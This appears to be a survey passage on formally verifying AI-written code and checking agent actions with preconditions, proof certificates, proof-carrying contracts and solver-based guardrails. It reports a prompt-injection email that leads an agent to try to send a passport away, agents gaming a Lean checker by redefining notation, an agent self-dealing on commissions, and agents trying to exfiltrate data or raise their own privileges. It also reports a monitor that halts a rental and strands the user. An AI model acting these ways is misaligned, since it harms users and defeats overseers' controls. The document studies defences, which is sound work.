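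Breitner considers verified checkers the real solution. His own checker, con-leche, can be trusted because it has been formally verified, like the validators that Tristan and Leroy proved correct for CompCert. He had just finished it when the Riemann proof appeared, and con-leche accepted the proof. The trusted base still includes whatever checks con-leche's own proof, and the specification of what Lean's logic allows.

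### Proving that programs don't crash

A mathematical theorem usually has an agreed statement before anyone proves it, but most software has nothing comparable, so somebody has to decide what to prove. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that got its specifications from existing tests. The tests came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source libraries by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see if any cause a crash. For each test, a developer writes a small program that passes the input to part of the library.

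A fuzz test already contains a rough specification, which is that every input should run to the end without an error. Fuzzing tries only some of the inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a project that aimed to cover them all. Claude proved that 239 test programs, covering 123 libraries, exit normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code as a check). The kernel of Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks.

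OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the project, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. It also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of a block of memory. When Claude had to patch a library before proving anything, the proof applies to the patched version and doesn't help people who run the old one.

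The property is also fairly weak. A library satisfies it even if it returns the wrong answer without crashing, or has a serious bug in a function that the test never calls. The project proved a stronger property for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library. It proved that the code implements RFC 1950, the public standard for that compressed format, which was possible because the standard defines the correct output.

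All the crash proofs are about compiled programs, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct and in effect make translation validation unnecessary for these programs. The security company Zellic has taken the same approach for x86, the processor design used in most PCs and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, says that working on compiled code greatly reduces the trusted base, and that x86 is notably harder to describe formally than RISC-V, the processor design that Anthropic and Theorem used. A proof about a RISC-V program doesn't carry over to an x86 program compiled from the same source, because a compiler bug can affect one and not the other.

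One has to trust a formal description of the machine instead of the compiler. Anthropic and Theorem's description includes the processor, the relevant behaviour of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. It assumes that the program runs as a single thread and contains all its library code, but many real programs run several threads and load libraries as they start. OpenNET lists multiple threads, libraries loaded at startup and malfunctioning hardware as sources of problems that the proofs don't cover. Anthropic is publishing some of the trusted components and has invited others to check them.

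### Translating code into a form that can be checked

When a model translates a program from one language to another, a validator can check the translation as it would check a compiler's output, as the C-to-Rust validator mentioned earlier does. But this requires a formal definition of what programs in each language mean, which some widely used languages lack. According to *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), Python has no precise written definition. In practice, it is defined by the behavior of CPython, a large program written mostly in C and Python.

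Andrews and Zhang had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean, line by line. An agent tests each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent reviews the work. By November 2026 reviewers had accepted 4,071 functions, and the project covered 16% of CPython. The proofs led to 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 can crash Python or corrupt its memory when someone runs ordinary Python code.

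One of their examples is a CPython function that calculates how many numbers are in a range, such as 4 for the range from 0 up to 10 in steps of 3 (0, 3, 6 and 9). The C code uses integers that wrap around to 0 when they reach 2^64. Lean's ordinary integers can grow without limit, so proofs about a copy that used them could not reveal a bug that depends on wrapping. The agent's copy therefore imitates C's arithmetic.

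Lean's kernel checks the theorems about the copy, but only tests and a review by another model connect the copy to the C code. If the copy and the C code differ on an input that no test covered, a theorem can be true of the copy but false of Python. This problem affects the bug reports less, because a developer can confirm a bug by running real Python. An equivalence checker would have to cover every input.

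According to OpenNET, Anthropic's project produced an interpreter for part of Python, written in Rust, with a proof that the interpreter matches a formal account of CPython's behaviour. The team also ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on the interpreter and on CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases. Since the proof already showed that the interpreter matches the formal account, these tests mainly checked whether that account describes CPython accurately.

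Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make a similar distinction in *The proof is in the spec*. They discuss a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software toolkits. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of proposed bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, call this a good way to find bugs but say it doesn't establish whether the code is correct. The accepted proofs cover only the model's own formal description and the properties it chose. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but says that hearing a system is "formally verified" gives him little confidence, since people use the phrase for very different things.

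A flaw in OpenVM, which produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly, shows how an error outside the proof can make an acceptance worthless. One of OpenVM's libraries checks a type of equation that many cryptographic protocols depend on. To save work, the library accepts a witness from the party producing the proof. Chaliasos and Pham (2026) report in *AI meets Cryptography 2* that the library left out one of the tests a valid witness must pass, so a dishonest party could make any equation of this type appear to hold. Their AI auditing tool found the flaw, people confirmed it, and OpenVM's developers fixed it. The proof system itself was sound, so it could correctly prove that the library had accepted an equation even when the equation was false.

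## What replaces the source program when the output is an action?

When an agent issues a refund or deletes a file, there is no source program to compare the action with. The closest substitute is the request that led to the action, along with the rules the agent must follow and the state of the world at the time. The state matters because it can change which action a request calls for. For instance, if a colleague has already refunded the customer, the correct response to a refund request is to do nothing.

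The researchers discussed below mostly don't present their systems as translation validation. But each part of the method that Pnueli and colleagues described has a rough counterpart for agents:

| Part of the method | For a compiler | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The program that someone wrote | The user's request, and the policy of whoever runs the agent |
| Target | The generated code | The action and its effects |
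| Common framework | A mathematical model that covers both programs | A model of the world's state, such as a set of payment records |
| Correct implementation | Refinement | The policy allows the action, and the action does what the user asked and nothing else |
| Proof method | A mapping between states, with an invariant | Conditions on the states before and after the action |
| Analyser | A tool that searches for a proof | Software, often a language model, that turns the request into conditions and collects evidence |
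| Proof checker | A small program that confirms each step | A small program outside the model that tests the conditions and can block the action |

The entries for agents are much less exact than the ones for compilers. "Correct implementation" in particular combines several claims that need different evidence.

### Permission, effect and purpose

Someone who checks an action may want to know whether the agent was allowed to take it (permission), whether it changed the right things (effect), and whether it served what the user wanted (purpose). Permission is a *precondition*, which must be true before the action. Effect consists of a *postcondition*, which must be true afterwards, and a *frame condition*, which requires everything else to stay the same. Write a for the action, s for the state before it and s′ for the state after it:

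> permission: P(s, a)
>
> effect: Q(s, a, s′), and s′(k) = s(k) for every record k that a is not meant to change

Purpose has no such formula, because it depends on what the user had in mind, which is in neither state.

An action can be permitted without serving the user's purpose. Suppose a company lets an agent both read and export its records, because different workflows need each. A user asks for a summary of anomalies in recent records, and the agent proposes to export all of them. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses this case to show the limits of ordinary access control, since the agent's credentials cover the export even though the request doesn't call for it.

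An action can also serve the user's purpose without being permitted, as when a customer sincerely wants a refund that the shop's rules don't allow. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) points out that a customer-service agent serves many people with different goals, so no single customer's wishes should determine what it may do. Checking that an action serves the user's purpose therefore can't replace checking that it is permitted.

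Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that nobody can verify whether an action served the user's purpose. Anyone can check a budget rule afterwards by looking up what the agent spent, but there is no such record of what the user had in mind. Asking the user later partly measures whether they can live with the result. Bhatia and Neuman recommend reporting a pass or fail for the rules and, separately, an openly uncertain estimate of whether the action matched the user's intent. Their argument is weaker for simple requests, since a customer who confirms that the agent refunded the charge they meant leaves little doubt. Separate results would still help in those cases, because people might otherwise take a pass on the rules as a pass on intent too.

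Zhu and Wang avoid the problem by checking actions against the request as the user stated it. Software reads the request and issues a short-lived certificate that limits the agent to certain kinds of action, records and amounts. If the user asks for a new entry of 23.50, for example, the certificate does not cover an entry of 2,350. A certificate can only remove permissions, so if the software misreads the request, the agent still can't exceed the company's fixed rules, but it can end up with more authority than the request justified. In tests with real models, the full system carried out no unsafe actions. It still accepted unsafe proposals at rates of 9% to 27%, but only as drafts that had not taken effect. Stricter processing eliminated these but made the system considerably less useful.

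Whether the user permitted an action is a yes-or-no question, but a checker that weighs permission against other factors can approve actions the user didn't permit. The checker in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rates both how well the request authorises an action and how much damage the action could do. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports a test with 84 actions that went beyond what the user had allowed. The checker gave 76 of them a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk.

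### Refunding a double charge

Consider an agent that works for an online shop. A customer writes that the shop charged them twice for order 1042 and asks for the extra 40 euros back. The agent finds two charges, A and B, and proposes to refund B. The conditions might look like this:

```
Precondition
  The person asking is the customer who placed order 1042.
  Order 1042 has exactly two charges, A and B, each for 40 euros,
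    both by direct debit from the same bank account.
  Nobody has refunded any part of A or B.
  The agent may refund up to 50 euros without approval.
```

Postcondition
  There is one new refund, for 40 euros, against charge B.

Frame condition
  Everything else in the shop's records is unchanged.
```

The payment company may already enforce some of this. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a guide for merchants, refunds can't exceed the original charge and can only go back to the original payment method. These limits would not stop the agent from refunding both A and B, which would make the order free, but the precondition does. It requires that nobody has refunded any part of A or B, so once the agent has refunded B, the checker rejects a refund of A.

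The frame condition is harder to get right. Taken literally, it would reject every refund, because a refund also reduces the shop's balance. One could add the balance to a list of permitted changes, but it is easy to leave something off such a list. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a system that derives indirect effects from general rules and in which nothing else changes without a cause. Given a rule that the balance equals payments minus refunds, a checker of this kind could calculate that the balance should fall by 40 euros.

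A refund can also affect other customers indirectly. Stripe pays refunds out of the shop's available balance. If there isn't enough, it holds card refunds until there is, and refunds to other payment methods fail. This refund could make another customer's refund fail later without changing that customer's records now. Other customers also keep buying things while the agent works, so a checker can't just compare all the shop's records before and after. It has to work out which changes came from the refund.

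An action can meet all of these conditions and still be wrong. The shop's software might have recorded one payment twice, so that the customer paid only once and the refund makes the order free. A stricter precondition could require A and B to match two separate payments at Stripe, which would show that both charges were real, but not that the second was a mistake. A customer who deliberately bought two 40-euro tickets and now regrets one might leave the same payment records. The checker could also look up how many tickets the customer ordered, but each added condition depends on another record being accurate.

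The postcondition also requires only a refund in the shop's records, while the customer wants money in their account. Stripe says customers see the credit about 5 to 10 business days later. If the account has closed, the bank may return the money, which can take up to 30 days. With direct debits, the customer can also receive the money twice if their bank starts a dispute at the same time as the refund. A checker that looks at the shop's records straight after the refund could miss both problems.

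### Certificates for single actions

Preconditions and postconditions come from Hoare logic, which the computer scientist Tony Hoare proposed in 1969 for proving programs correct. Its basic statement is the *triple* {P} C {Q}. This means that if P is true before the program C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. For example:

> {x < 10} x := x + 1 {x < 11}

This triple covers every value of x below 10. Triples can also be chained if the postcondition of one step guarantees the precondition of the next. The two steps together then lead from the first precondition to the last postcondition.

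Proving a triple for the refund tool would require showing that the tool works in every state that meets the precondition, which involves software at Stripe and the customer's bank. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) uses Hoare logic in a less demanding way. An *action certificate*, written in Lean, contains one action and the states before and after it. It also contains proofs that the first state satisfies the precondition, that the two states together satisfy the postcondition, and that the action leads from the first state to the second. It therefore certifies one use of a tool, much as translation validation certifies one run of a compiler.

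In Koomullil's design, a language model proposes actions and a small program decides whether to carry them out. In one invented example, an agent tidies a user's project notes by deleting drafts older than 30 days. Before each deletion, the file must exist, be more than 30 days old, belong to the user, and be inside the area where the agent may work. Afterwards, the file must be gone (the postcondition) and everything else must be unchanged (the frame condition). The agent can delete a 52-day-old file called "old_meeting", but not a design document that belongs to the user's team. Seven of the nine proposed deletions go ahead.

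A *trajectory certificate* joins several action certificates and requires each step to start in exactly the state where the previous one ended. If a colleague saves a file between two steps, and the model of the state includes that file, the certificate fails even though the agent did nothing wrong. Koomullil outlines an extension in which parallel steps declare the outside changes they can tolerate, but has not yet implemented it in Lean.

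The Lean theorems about these certificates depend on no axioms, not even the three standard ones. Koomullil warns against reading too much into this. It rules out hidden mathematical assumptions, but people wrote the conditions, and the proof doesn't show that they chose the right ones. In the notes example, the user wanted to delete old drafts, but none of the four conditions requires the file to be a draft. If the agent mistook a finished report from last year for a draft, the checker would let it delete the report. The proofs also apply to a model of the state. Koomullil worked through only one sequence of actions in Lean, a three-step example with a counter.

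Koomullil also tested conditions of this kind on an agent that managed files. He inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into the agent's work, because attempts to trick the model, GPT-5, into proposing them almost always failed. Without a check, all 18 went through. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 5, and the Hoare-style conditions blocked 12, or 67%, well short of the 95% target set in advance. Neither method blocked any of six legitimate actions, such as deletions.

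All six unsafe actions that got past the Hoare-style check satisfied the conditions as written. One moved a recently changed file, and the rule for moving files had no condition on when they were last changed. The other five were deletions in a task that allowed up to five, and the check blocked a sixth deletion. It is debatable whether those five were unsafe, since the rules permitted them. Blocking any of the six actions would have required changing the rules, not improving the proof.

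Other systems use preconditions without certifying the result in this way. *StateMirror* (2026) treats a coding agent's tool call as faulty if it relies on a false assumption about the workspace, such as that a missing file exists. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a settlement tool can run only once a stated goal has been met.

### How agents differ from compilers

A source program has an exact meaning before the compiler starts, while most requests to agents are in ordinary language, and many are far vaguer than the refund request. A person or a model has to turn the request into conditions, and any mistakes become part of the specification. That person or model is therefore in the trusted base. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that new subgoals come up while the agent works, so users can't avoid the problem by listing every permission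 in advance.

A compiler's validator can read both programs in full, but a checker for actions has information about only part of the world, and that information may be out of date. *ToolGate* (2026) describes a system that keeps its own model of the state and checks each tool's result before updating the model. In a simplified example, a tool lists the files in a folder, and the list passes only if it matches the folder in the model. If another program had added a file since the last update, the system would reject a correct list, an error called a false reject.

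Missing information can also lead to false accepts. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents*, one task involved cancelling jobs, some of which were off limits. Checkers that had explicit rules but couldn't see the outputs of earlier tool calls missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations, no better than the 55% they missed when they had only the user's original request. The rules didn't help because the checkers couldn't reliably tell which jobs the rules covered. Evidence about the result can mislead a checker too. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a web agent that produces the expected page but has changed the wrong account.

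Validating the MUX program once covered every possible run of the compiled loop. Checking one refund doesn't show that the next is acceptable, so every action needs its own check. Each check is much easier than comparing two programs, and for a refund it takes only a few database lookups. Most of the difficulty is in choosing which conditions to check.

When an agent's action is to run a program it has written, a check of the state beforehand doesn't cover everything the program might do, so methods for analysing programs become useful again. *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling* (2026) applies them to scripts that call a payment service. In one example, a script uses a language model to read a message, work out half of a bill and transfer that amount. A tool can analyse the script to see whether every call will meet the service's preconditions, and reject a faulty script before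 it moves any money.

Finally, an agent often has no safe fallback like a compiler's unoptimised code, and stopping halfway can be worse than never starting. In Bhatia and Neuman's example, an agent tries to rent an apartment for its user. It pays a holding deposit, which the user loses if the application isn't completed. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly refuses and ends the process, so the user loses both the deposit and the apartment. A person could have negotiated, or decided that the apartment was worth the loss of privacy.

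Bhatia and Neuman suggest that each permission to do something costly should come with a remedy, such as cancelling a pending charge, that takes effect if a later step fails. But nothing can recover a forfeited deposit, so in such cases they want the system to explain the choice to the user before it stops. This works only if the user is available to answer, and they may be asleep or offline.

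## What can a proof attached to an action establish?

A proof attached to an action can establish that certain conditions will stay true in every outcome that a mathematical model of the action allows. The recipient only has to check the proof, so it doesn't matter how honest or capable the agent is. The proof can't establish that the model matches the world, or that the conditions are the ones people care about.

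### Programs that come with a proof

Operating systems often have to run programs from untrusted sources. They can monitor each program as it runs, which slows it down, or require a digital signature from a trusted person, who may still have made a mistake. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes another approach, in which the program's producer proves that the program obeys a safety policy published by the recipient and sends the proof with the program. The recipient checks the proof once and can then run the program any number of times without monitoring it.

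Necula's main example is a machine-code routine that adds up the numbers in a list. The policy lets it read only memory that holds data of the right kind. The computer stores an empty list as 0, and any other list as the address of its first cell. From the routine's instructions, the recipient computes a *verification condition*, a formula whose proof guarantees that the routine obeys the policy. Each instruction that reads memory adds a requirement to this formula. For the one that reads the first cell of a list r, the requirement is

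> if r is a list and r ≠ 0, then r is a readable address.

This follows from the policy's rules about lists. The condition r ≠ 0 appears because the routine tests for an empty list before reading. If the programmer had left out the test, the producer would also have to prove that 0 is a readable address, and no rule supports that.

The recipient computes the verification condition itself, so the producer can't substitute an easier one. Tampering is harmless for the same reason. If someone alters the program or the proof in transit, the check nearly always fails, and if it succeeds, the altered program is safe too. Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied the method to an operating system kernel, which runs the programs it accepts without further checks.

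Translation validation checks a program against its source, whereas here the recipient checks a program against a policy, so a routine that never reads forbidden memory but adds up the numbers wrongly would pass. Both methods need code that the checker can read in full, and such code is rarely available for an agent's actions.

### A contract with a travel agency

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* adapts the method to the tool calls of AI agents, in a framework called PC2. In its main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which may put the agency's interests first. The two sides therefore sign a formal contract with three *clauses* that must hold at every moment:

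- The agent has committed at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- The passport has gone to nobody except the consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The ratings come from a language model and a prompt that both sides agree on when they sign. The contract also sets a goal of confirmed rooms for all three nights and a visa. The family deposits 300 euros, separate from the travel budget. The agency receives the deposit once its agent proves that the goal is met, without needing the family's approval. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the deposit back.

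A program called the Airlock enforces the contract. It holds the deposit and the passport, and it runs the agent in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other systems. The agent can affect the outside world only by asking the Airlock to run a tool, such as one that books a hotel or sends the passport. Each request must include a proof written in Lean.

### What the agent has to prove

The Airlock needs a *tool model* for each tool, which specifies, for each input and starting state, all the states the system may pass through while the tool runs. A model of the booking tool would include the state in which the service hasn't answered yet, as well as the states after a refusal and after a confirmation. The model must include every state that can occur, and it may also include states that never do.

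From the clauses and the tool models, the Airlock works out the statement that the agent has to prove for each call, known as the call's *obligation*. Write C(s) for "all the clauses hold in state s", and D(s, s′) for "the model allows state s′ during this call if it starts from s". The call is acceptable from s if

> D(s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and C(s′) holds for every such s′.

The second half is the main requirement. The first half is needed because if the model listed no outcomes for a call, "every listed outcome satisfies the clauses" would be trivially true, and the Airlock would run a call that nobody had modelled.

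The agent may see only part of the state. For example, it can't see the contents of the passport. The obligation therefore requires the call to be acceptable from every state that satisfies the clauses and looks the same to the agent. If the outcome depends on something hidden, the agent must prove that the call is safe whatever the hidden value is.

A PC2 proof has to exist before the call runs, so it must cover every possible result of the call. This is a stronger requirement than the one in Koomullil's action certificates, which contain the actual state after the action.

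### One accepted call and two refused ones

The agency's agent first tries to book Hotel Belvedere for 260 euros, because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The price is well within the budget, but Belvedere has no rating yet. The tool model allows for the booking to succeed, which would violate the clause about ratings. The obligation is therefore false and has no valid proof, so the Airlock refuses the call. The agent then asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again, hoping for a better one, and gets the same recorded answer.

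Next it has Hotel Aurora rated, which scores 8, and asks to book the first night for 900 euros. The request looks like this, with a slightly simplified proof:

```
tool call   book("Aurora", 1, 900)
proof       by intro r; cases r <;> decide
```

The proof takes an arbitrary response `r` from the booking service and splits it into the possible cases, which Lean checks by calculation. If the service refuses, spending stays at 0. If it confirms, the total is 900, below 2,000, and the rating of 8 is above 7. The passport stays where it is in both cases. The Airlock accepts the proof and makes the booking.

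Later the agent downloads an email, supposedly from the visa office, with instructions to send the passport to x@visa.io. This is a *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. The agent follows the instructions and asks the Airlock to send the passport. The clauses allow only the consulate as a recipient, so this obligation is false too, and the Airlock refuses. The agent can't paste the passport into an ordinary email because it never has access to the passport's contents.

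The Airlock doesn't identify the email as an attack or the Belvedere booking as self-dealing, and it doesn't need to. But it can't stop self-dealing that the clauses allow. If Belvedere had scored 7, the agent could have booked it for the commission even if a better hotel cost less.

An agent could also try to cheat by changing what the obligation means. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* reports that agents have exploited a Lean submission system by redefining its notation. If an agent can make the text of the obligation mean "true", proving it is trivial. The Airlock must therefore do its own construction of the obligation from the agreed definitions, as Necula's recipient does when it computes its own verification condition.

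### What happens while the agent is thinking

Finding and checking a proof takes time, and the state may change in the meantime. Between the agent's calls, the Airlock repeatedly runs a *control step*, in which it waits, corrects a problem or ends the contract. Each request specifies how many control steps its proof allows for. If more have passed by the time the proof is ready, the Airlock doesn't run the call.

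*Proof-Carrying Contracts* illustrates the control step with an agent that runs computing jobs on a budget. The jobs continue to cost money while the Airlock shuts them down, so the contract has to keep some money in reserve. Let b be the bill so far, r the cost per minute, h the number of minutes a shutdown takes, and B the budget. The clause is

> b + r × h ≤ B

and the Airlock may wait for another p minutes only if

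> b + r × (p + h) ≤ B.

Suppose the budget is 100 euros, the bill so far is 80, the jobs cost 2 euros a minute, a shutdown takes 5 minutes, and the Airlock waits 4 minutes at a time. It can wait once, because the wait and a shutdown would bring the bill to 80 + 2 × (4 + 5) = 98 euros. Four minutes later the bill is 88, and waiting again could bring it to 106. The Airlock therefore stops the jobs, and the bill ends at no more than 98. It doesn't need the agent's help to stop them, so a slow or uncooperative agent can't overspend by letting the jobs run.

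### From the records to the world

PC2's basic theorem is that all the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, including while calls are running, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. A second theorem covers how a contract ends. At most one of three things can happen: it never starts because the initial conditions don't hold, it pays out after the agent proves the goal, or it terminates as agreed, for instance with a refund. If there is a deadline, the Airlock begins the payout or the termination by then. The definitions and proofs are also available in Lean.

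These theorems are about the contract's state, which describes the world using records such as bookings and amounts. Three of PC2's assumptions, called coverage, fidelity and adequacy, connect the proofs to what the parties care about.

*Coverage* requires the tool models to include every state change that can occur during a call. Suppose the booking service puts guests in an unrated sister hotel when Aurora is full. If the model leaves this out, the agent can still prove its obligation, and the Airlock then makes a booking that violates the ratings clause.

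*Fidelity* requires the state to keep describing the world correctly. Suppose the service moves the family to the sister hotel but continues to report a booking at Aurora. The records would still satisfy every clause, even though the family is staying at an unrated hotel.

*Adequacy* requires that whenever the records are correct and satisfy the clauses, the parties have the protection they want, and that whenever correct records satisfy the formula for the goal, the intended goal has been met. The formula for the travel contract's goal requires a room on each of three nights but doesn't specify where. Rooms in three different cities would satisfy it, and the agency could collect its 300 euros. Once the parties have defined the protection they want in the same formal language, they can prove that the clauses guarantee it. But they still have to decide whether that definition expresses what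 they mean.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* uses a payment ledger to show how one might establish fidelity. Before each payment, the Airlock writes the maximum amount in its ledger. Then it asks a payment provider to issue something with a spending limit, such as a single-use virtual card. If a is the amount charged, u is the card's limit and r is the amount in the ledger, then

> a ≤ u ≤ r

holds for every payment. Adding up all the payments shows that the total charged is at most the total in the ledger, which the clause keeps at or below 2,000 euros. The order of the steps matters. If the Airlock waited for a receipt before updating the ledger, a hotel could charge the card while the ledger was still empty. The Airlock also has to keep the entry if the request times out, because the provider may have issued the card anyway.

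The argument still depends on the provider never letting a merchant charge more than the limit. If the provider allows charges slightly over the limit, the ledger has to include the extra amount. Similarly, a digital signature can show that a hotel booking confirmation is authentic, but not that the hotel will hold the room.

### Why the guarantee holds for any agent

PC2 also assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the Airlock runs as designed, that its control step preserves the clauses, and that the agent is isolated. None of these assumptions concerns the agent's reasoning or motives, so the guarantee holds for any agent, including one that an attacker has hijacked. Replacing the model therefore doesn't require a new safety argument.

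This depends on isolating the agent. If the agent had its own copy of the family's card number, it could pay a hotel without going through the Airlock, and the ledger would no longer cover everything the family owed. The sandbox blocks all network access except, if the contract allows it, a connection to the company that runs the agent's model. That company receives whatever the agent sends to the model, and the Airlock requires no proof for this because no tool call is involved. The parties therefore have to decide whether the company may see the family's travel plans.

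The guarantee is only that the agent won't break the contract, not that it will succeed. An agent that never finds a proof, or does nothing for 30 days, meets this guarantee. PC2's usefulness therefore depends on how often agents can find the proofs they need in time, which *Proof-Carrying Contracts* doesn't measure. It reports no tests on real tasks, no figures for the time or compute needed to find proofs, and no evidence about whether people can write contracts that capture what they want. It recommends that future tests report completed tasks alongside violations, so that a system can't look good by refusing everything. The framework also covers only one agent under one contract.

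### Turning a policy into an equation

A PC2 proof is meant for an Airlock that can read the contract's records, but sometimes the recipient of an action shouldn't see the data that justify it. For example, a seller may want to know that a purchase is within the buyer's budget, while the buyer wants to keep the budget private. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* proposes a method that could be used in such cases. It translates the policy into arithmetic and attaches a short cryptographic proof that the arithmetic is correct.

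In this translation, 0 means true and any positive number means false. The statement x = y becomes (x − y)², which is 0 exactly when x and y are equal. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of nonnegative numbers is 0 only if all of them are 0. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is 0 if at least one factor is 0.

Suppose a policy requires a refund to be exactly 40 euros and to go to account 7 or account 9. If a is the amount and k is the account number, the policy becomes

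> (a − 40)² + (k − 7)² × (k − 9)².

| Proposed refund | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 euros to account 9 | 0 + 4 × 0 = 0 | valid |
| 45 euros to account 9 | 25 + 4 × 0 = 25 | invalid |
| 40 euros to account 8 | 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 | invalid |

The squares prevent errors from cancelling out. Without them, "the amount is 40 and the account is 7" would become (a − 40) + (k − 7), and a refund of 41 euros to account 6 would give 1 − 1 = 0. Inequalities, such as a spending limit, use a separate check that gives 0 if the condition holds and 1 otherwise.

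The method can also handle calculations with many steps. The agent supplies a table in which each line either is a starting point or follows from another line. This table shows that 2² = 4:

| Line | Base | Exponent | Result | Follows from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | (starting point) |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Each line after the first must have the same base as the line it follows from, an exponent 1 larger, and a result equal to that line's result times the base. These conditions are also equations, so the whole table, which is the witness for the answer, can be checked by testing whether a sum equals 0. A table with only the last line would fail even though 2² is 4, because the line it depends on is missing.

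A cryptographic system would then turn the witness into a short proof that some data exist which make the sum 0. The recipient can check this proof without repeating the calculation and, in some versions, without learning the private data. The finished certificate identifies the policy and the action and includes any public data needed for the check. It also identifies the approved settings of the cryptographic system, because a proof made with other settings may be worthless.

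But a proof that suitable private data exist is only useful if the public part of the certificate ties those data to something the seller trusts, such as a budget figure signed by a bank. Otherwise, a buyer's agent could make up a "budget" large enough for any purchase. The proof also depends on cryptographic assumptions and has a small chance of error, and a bug in the translation from policy to equations could make it meaningless. The missing test in OpenVM's library shows how much damage a small omission can do. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* gives the mathematics and an outline of the system, but no full implementation or measurements of how long the proofs take to produce.

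### Asking a solver whether an action fits the rules

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each action itself instead of relying on a proof from the agent, because a proof written by a model might not match the action the model then takes. The agent submits its action in a fixed format, and ordinary code translates it into a formula. An SMT solver, the type of program behind Alive2, then determines whether the current state, the action and a set of safety axioms can all be true together. If they can't, the system blocks the action.

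Suppose the axioms limit transfers to 500 yuan a day, and an agent splits a transfer of 600 yuan into 350 and 250. The system allows the first transfer. The second would be within the limit on its own, but the state records the first, and 350 + 250 ≤ 500 is false, so the solver finds a contradiction.

This works if the system has complete information about the state. Otherwise, an action can be consistent with the axioms and the available information but still break the axioms in the actual state. Suppose the system has only a range for the total of earlier transfers, 100 to 400 yuan, and the agent asks to send 250. The solver can satisfy all the formulas by setting the earlier total to 100, which makes the new total 350, so the system would allow the transfer. If the earlier total was actually 400, the new total is 650, which breaks the axioms.

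The solver's test and the one needed for safety are different:

An action is consistent if it obeys the axioms in at least one state that fits the system's information, and safe if it obeys them in every such state.

PC2's obligation has the second form. A solver can check it too, as Alive2 does for compilers, by looking for a case in which the action breaks an axiom and allowing the action only if there is none. Wu and colleagues prove that their system never reaches a state that violates the axioms, but the proof assumes that the system tracks every relevant fact and that each action has exactly one result. Under those assumptions, the two tests give the same result. They would give different results for a bank account that other people also use, unless the system looked up the balance before each check and nothing changed in between.

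Wu and colleagues tested the system on 90 sequences of transfers. In 30, an agent tried to get around the daily limit by splitting a payment. In another 30, it tried to change the limit or its own privileges, and the last 30 were legitimate. They compared the solver with simple rules that look at one action at a time, and with a language model acting as a judge. The table shows the share of attacks that each method blocked:

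| Model acting as the agent | Single-action rules | Model as judge | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 83% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 53% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Flash | 98% | 75% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50% | 43% | 100% |

A sixth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced no valid runs. The solver blocked no legitimate transfers, and the only false alarms came from the judge in the GPT-5.4 runs. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision on average, and the judge took about 15 seconds.

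The perfect score is unsurprising, because the attacks are defined as violations of the same axioms that the solver enforces, so a correct implementation should block all of them. Wu and colleagues present the tests as an illustration of the mechanism, not as a benchmark. The single-action rules are also a weak baseline, since a few lines of code that kept a running total would catch split payments too.

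A second test is closer to real work. Kimi K2.5 had to send confidential data from a company's internal network to the public internet, against the company's rules. The agent could read the data only while connected to the internal network, and reading it permanently marked the session, which prevented a switch to the public network. The agent worked out how to switch networks and read the data, but then found that it couldn't reach the public network to send it. It tried to change the rules, but the system blocked that too. After 12 rounds it gave up, describing the situation as a catch-22. The mark also blocks harmless actions. An employee's agent that had read one confidential file could no longer go online in that session, even to look up a train time.

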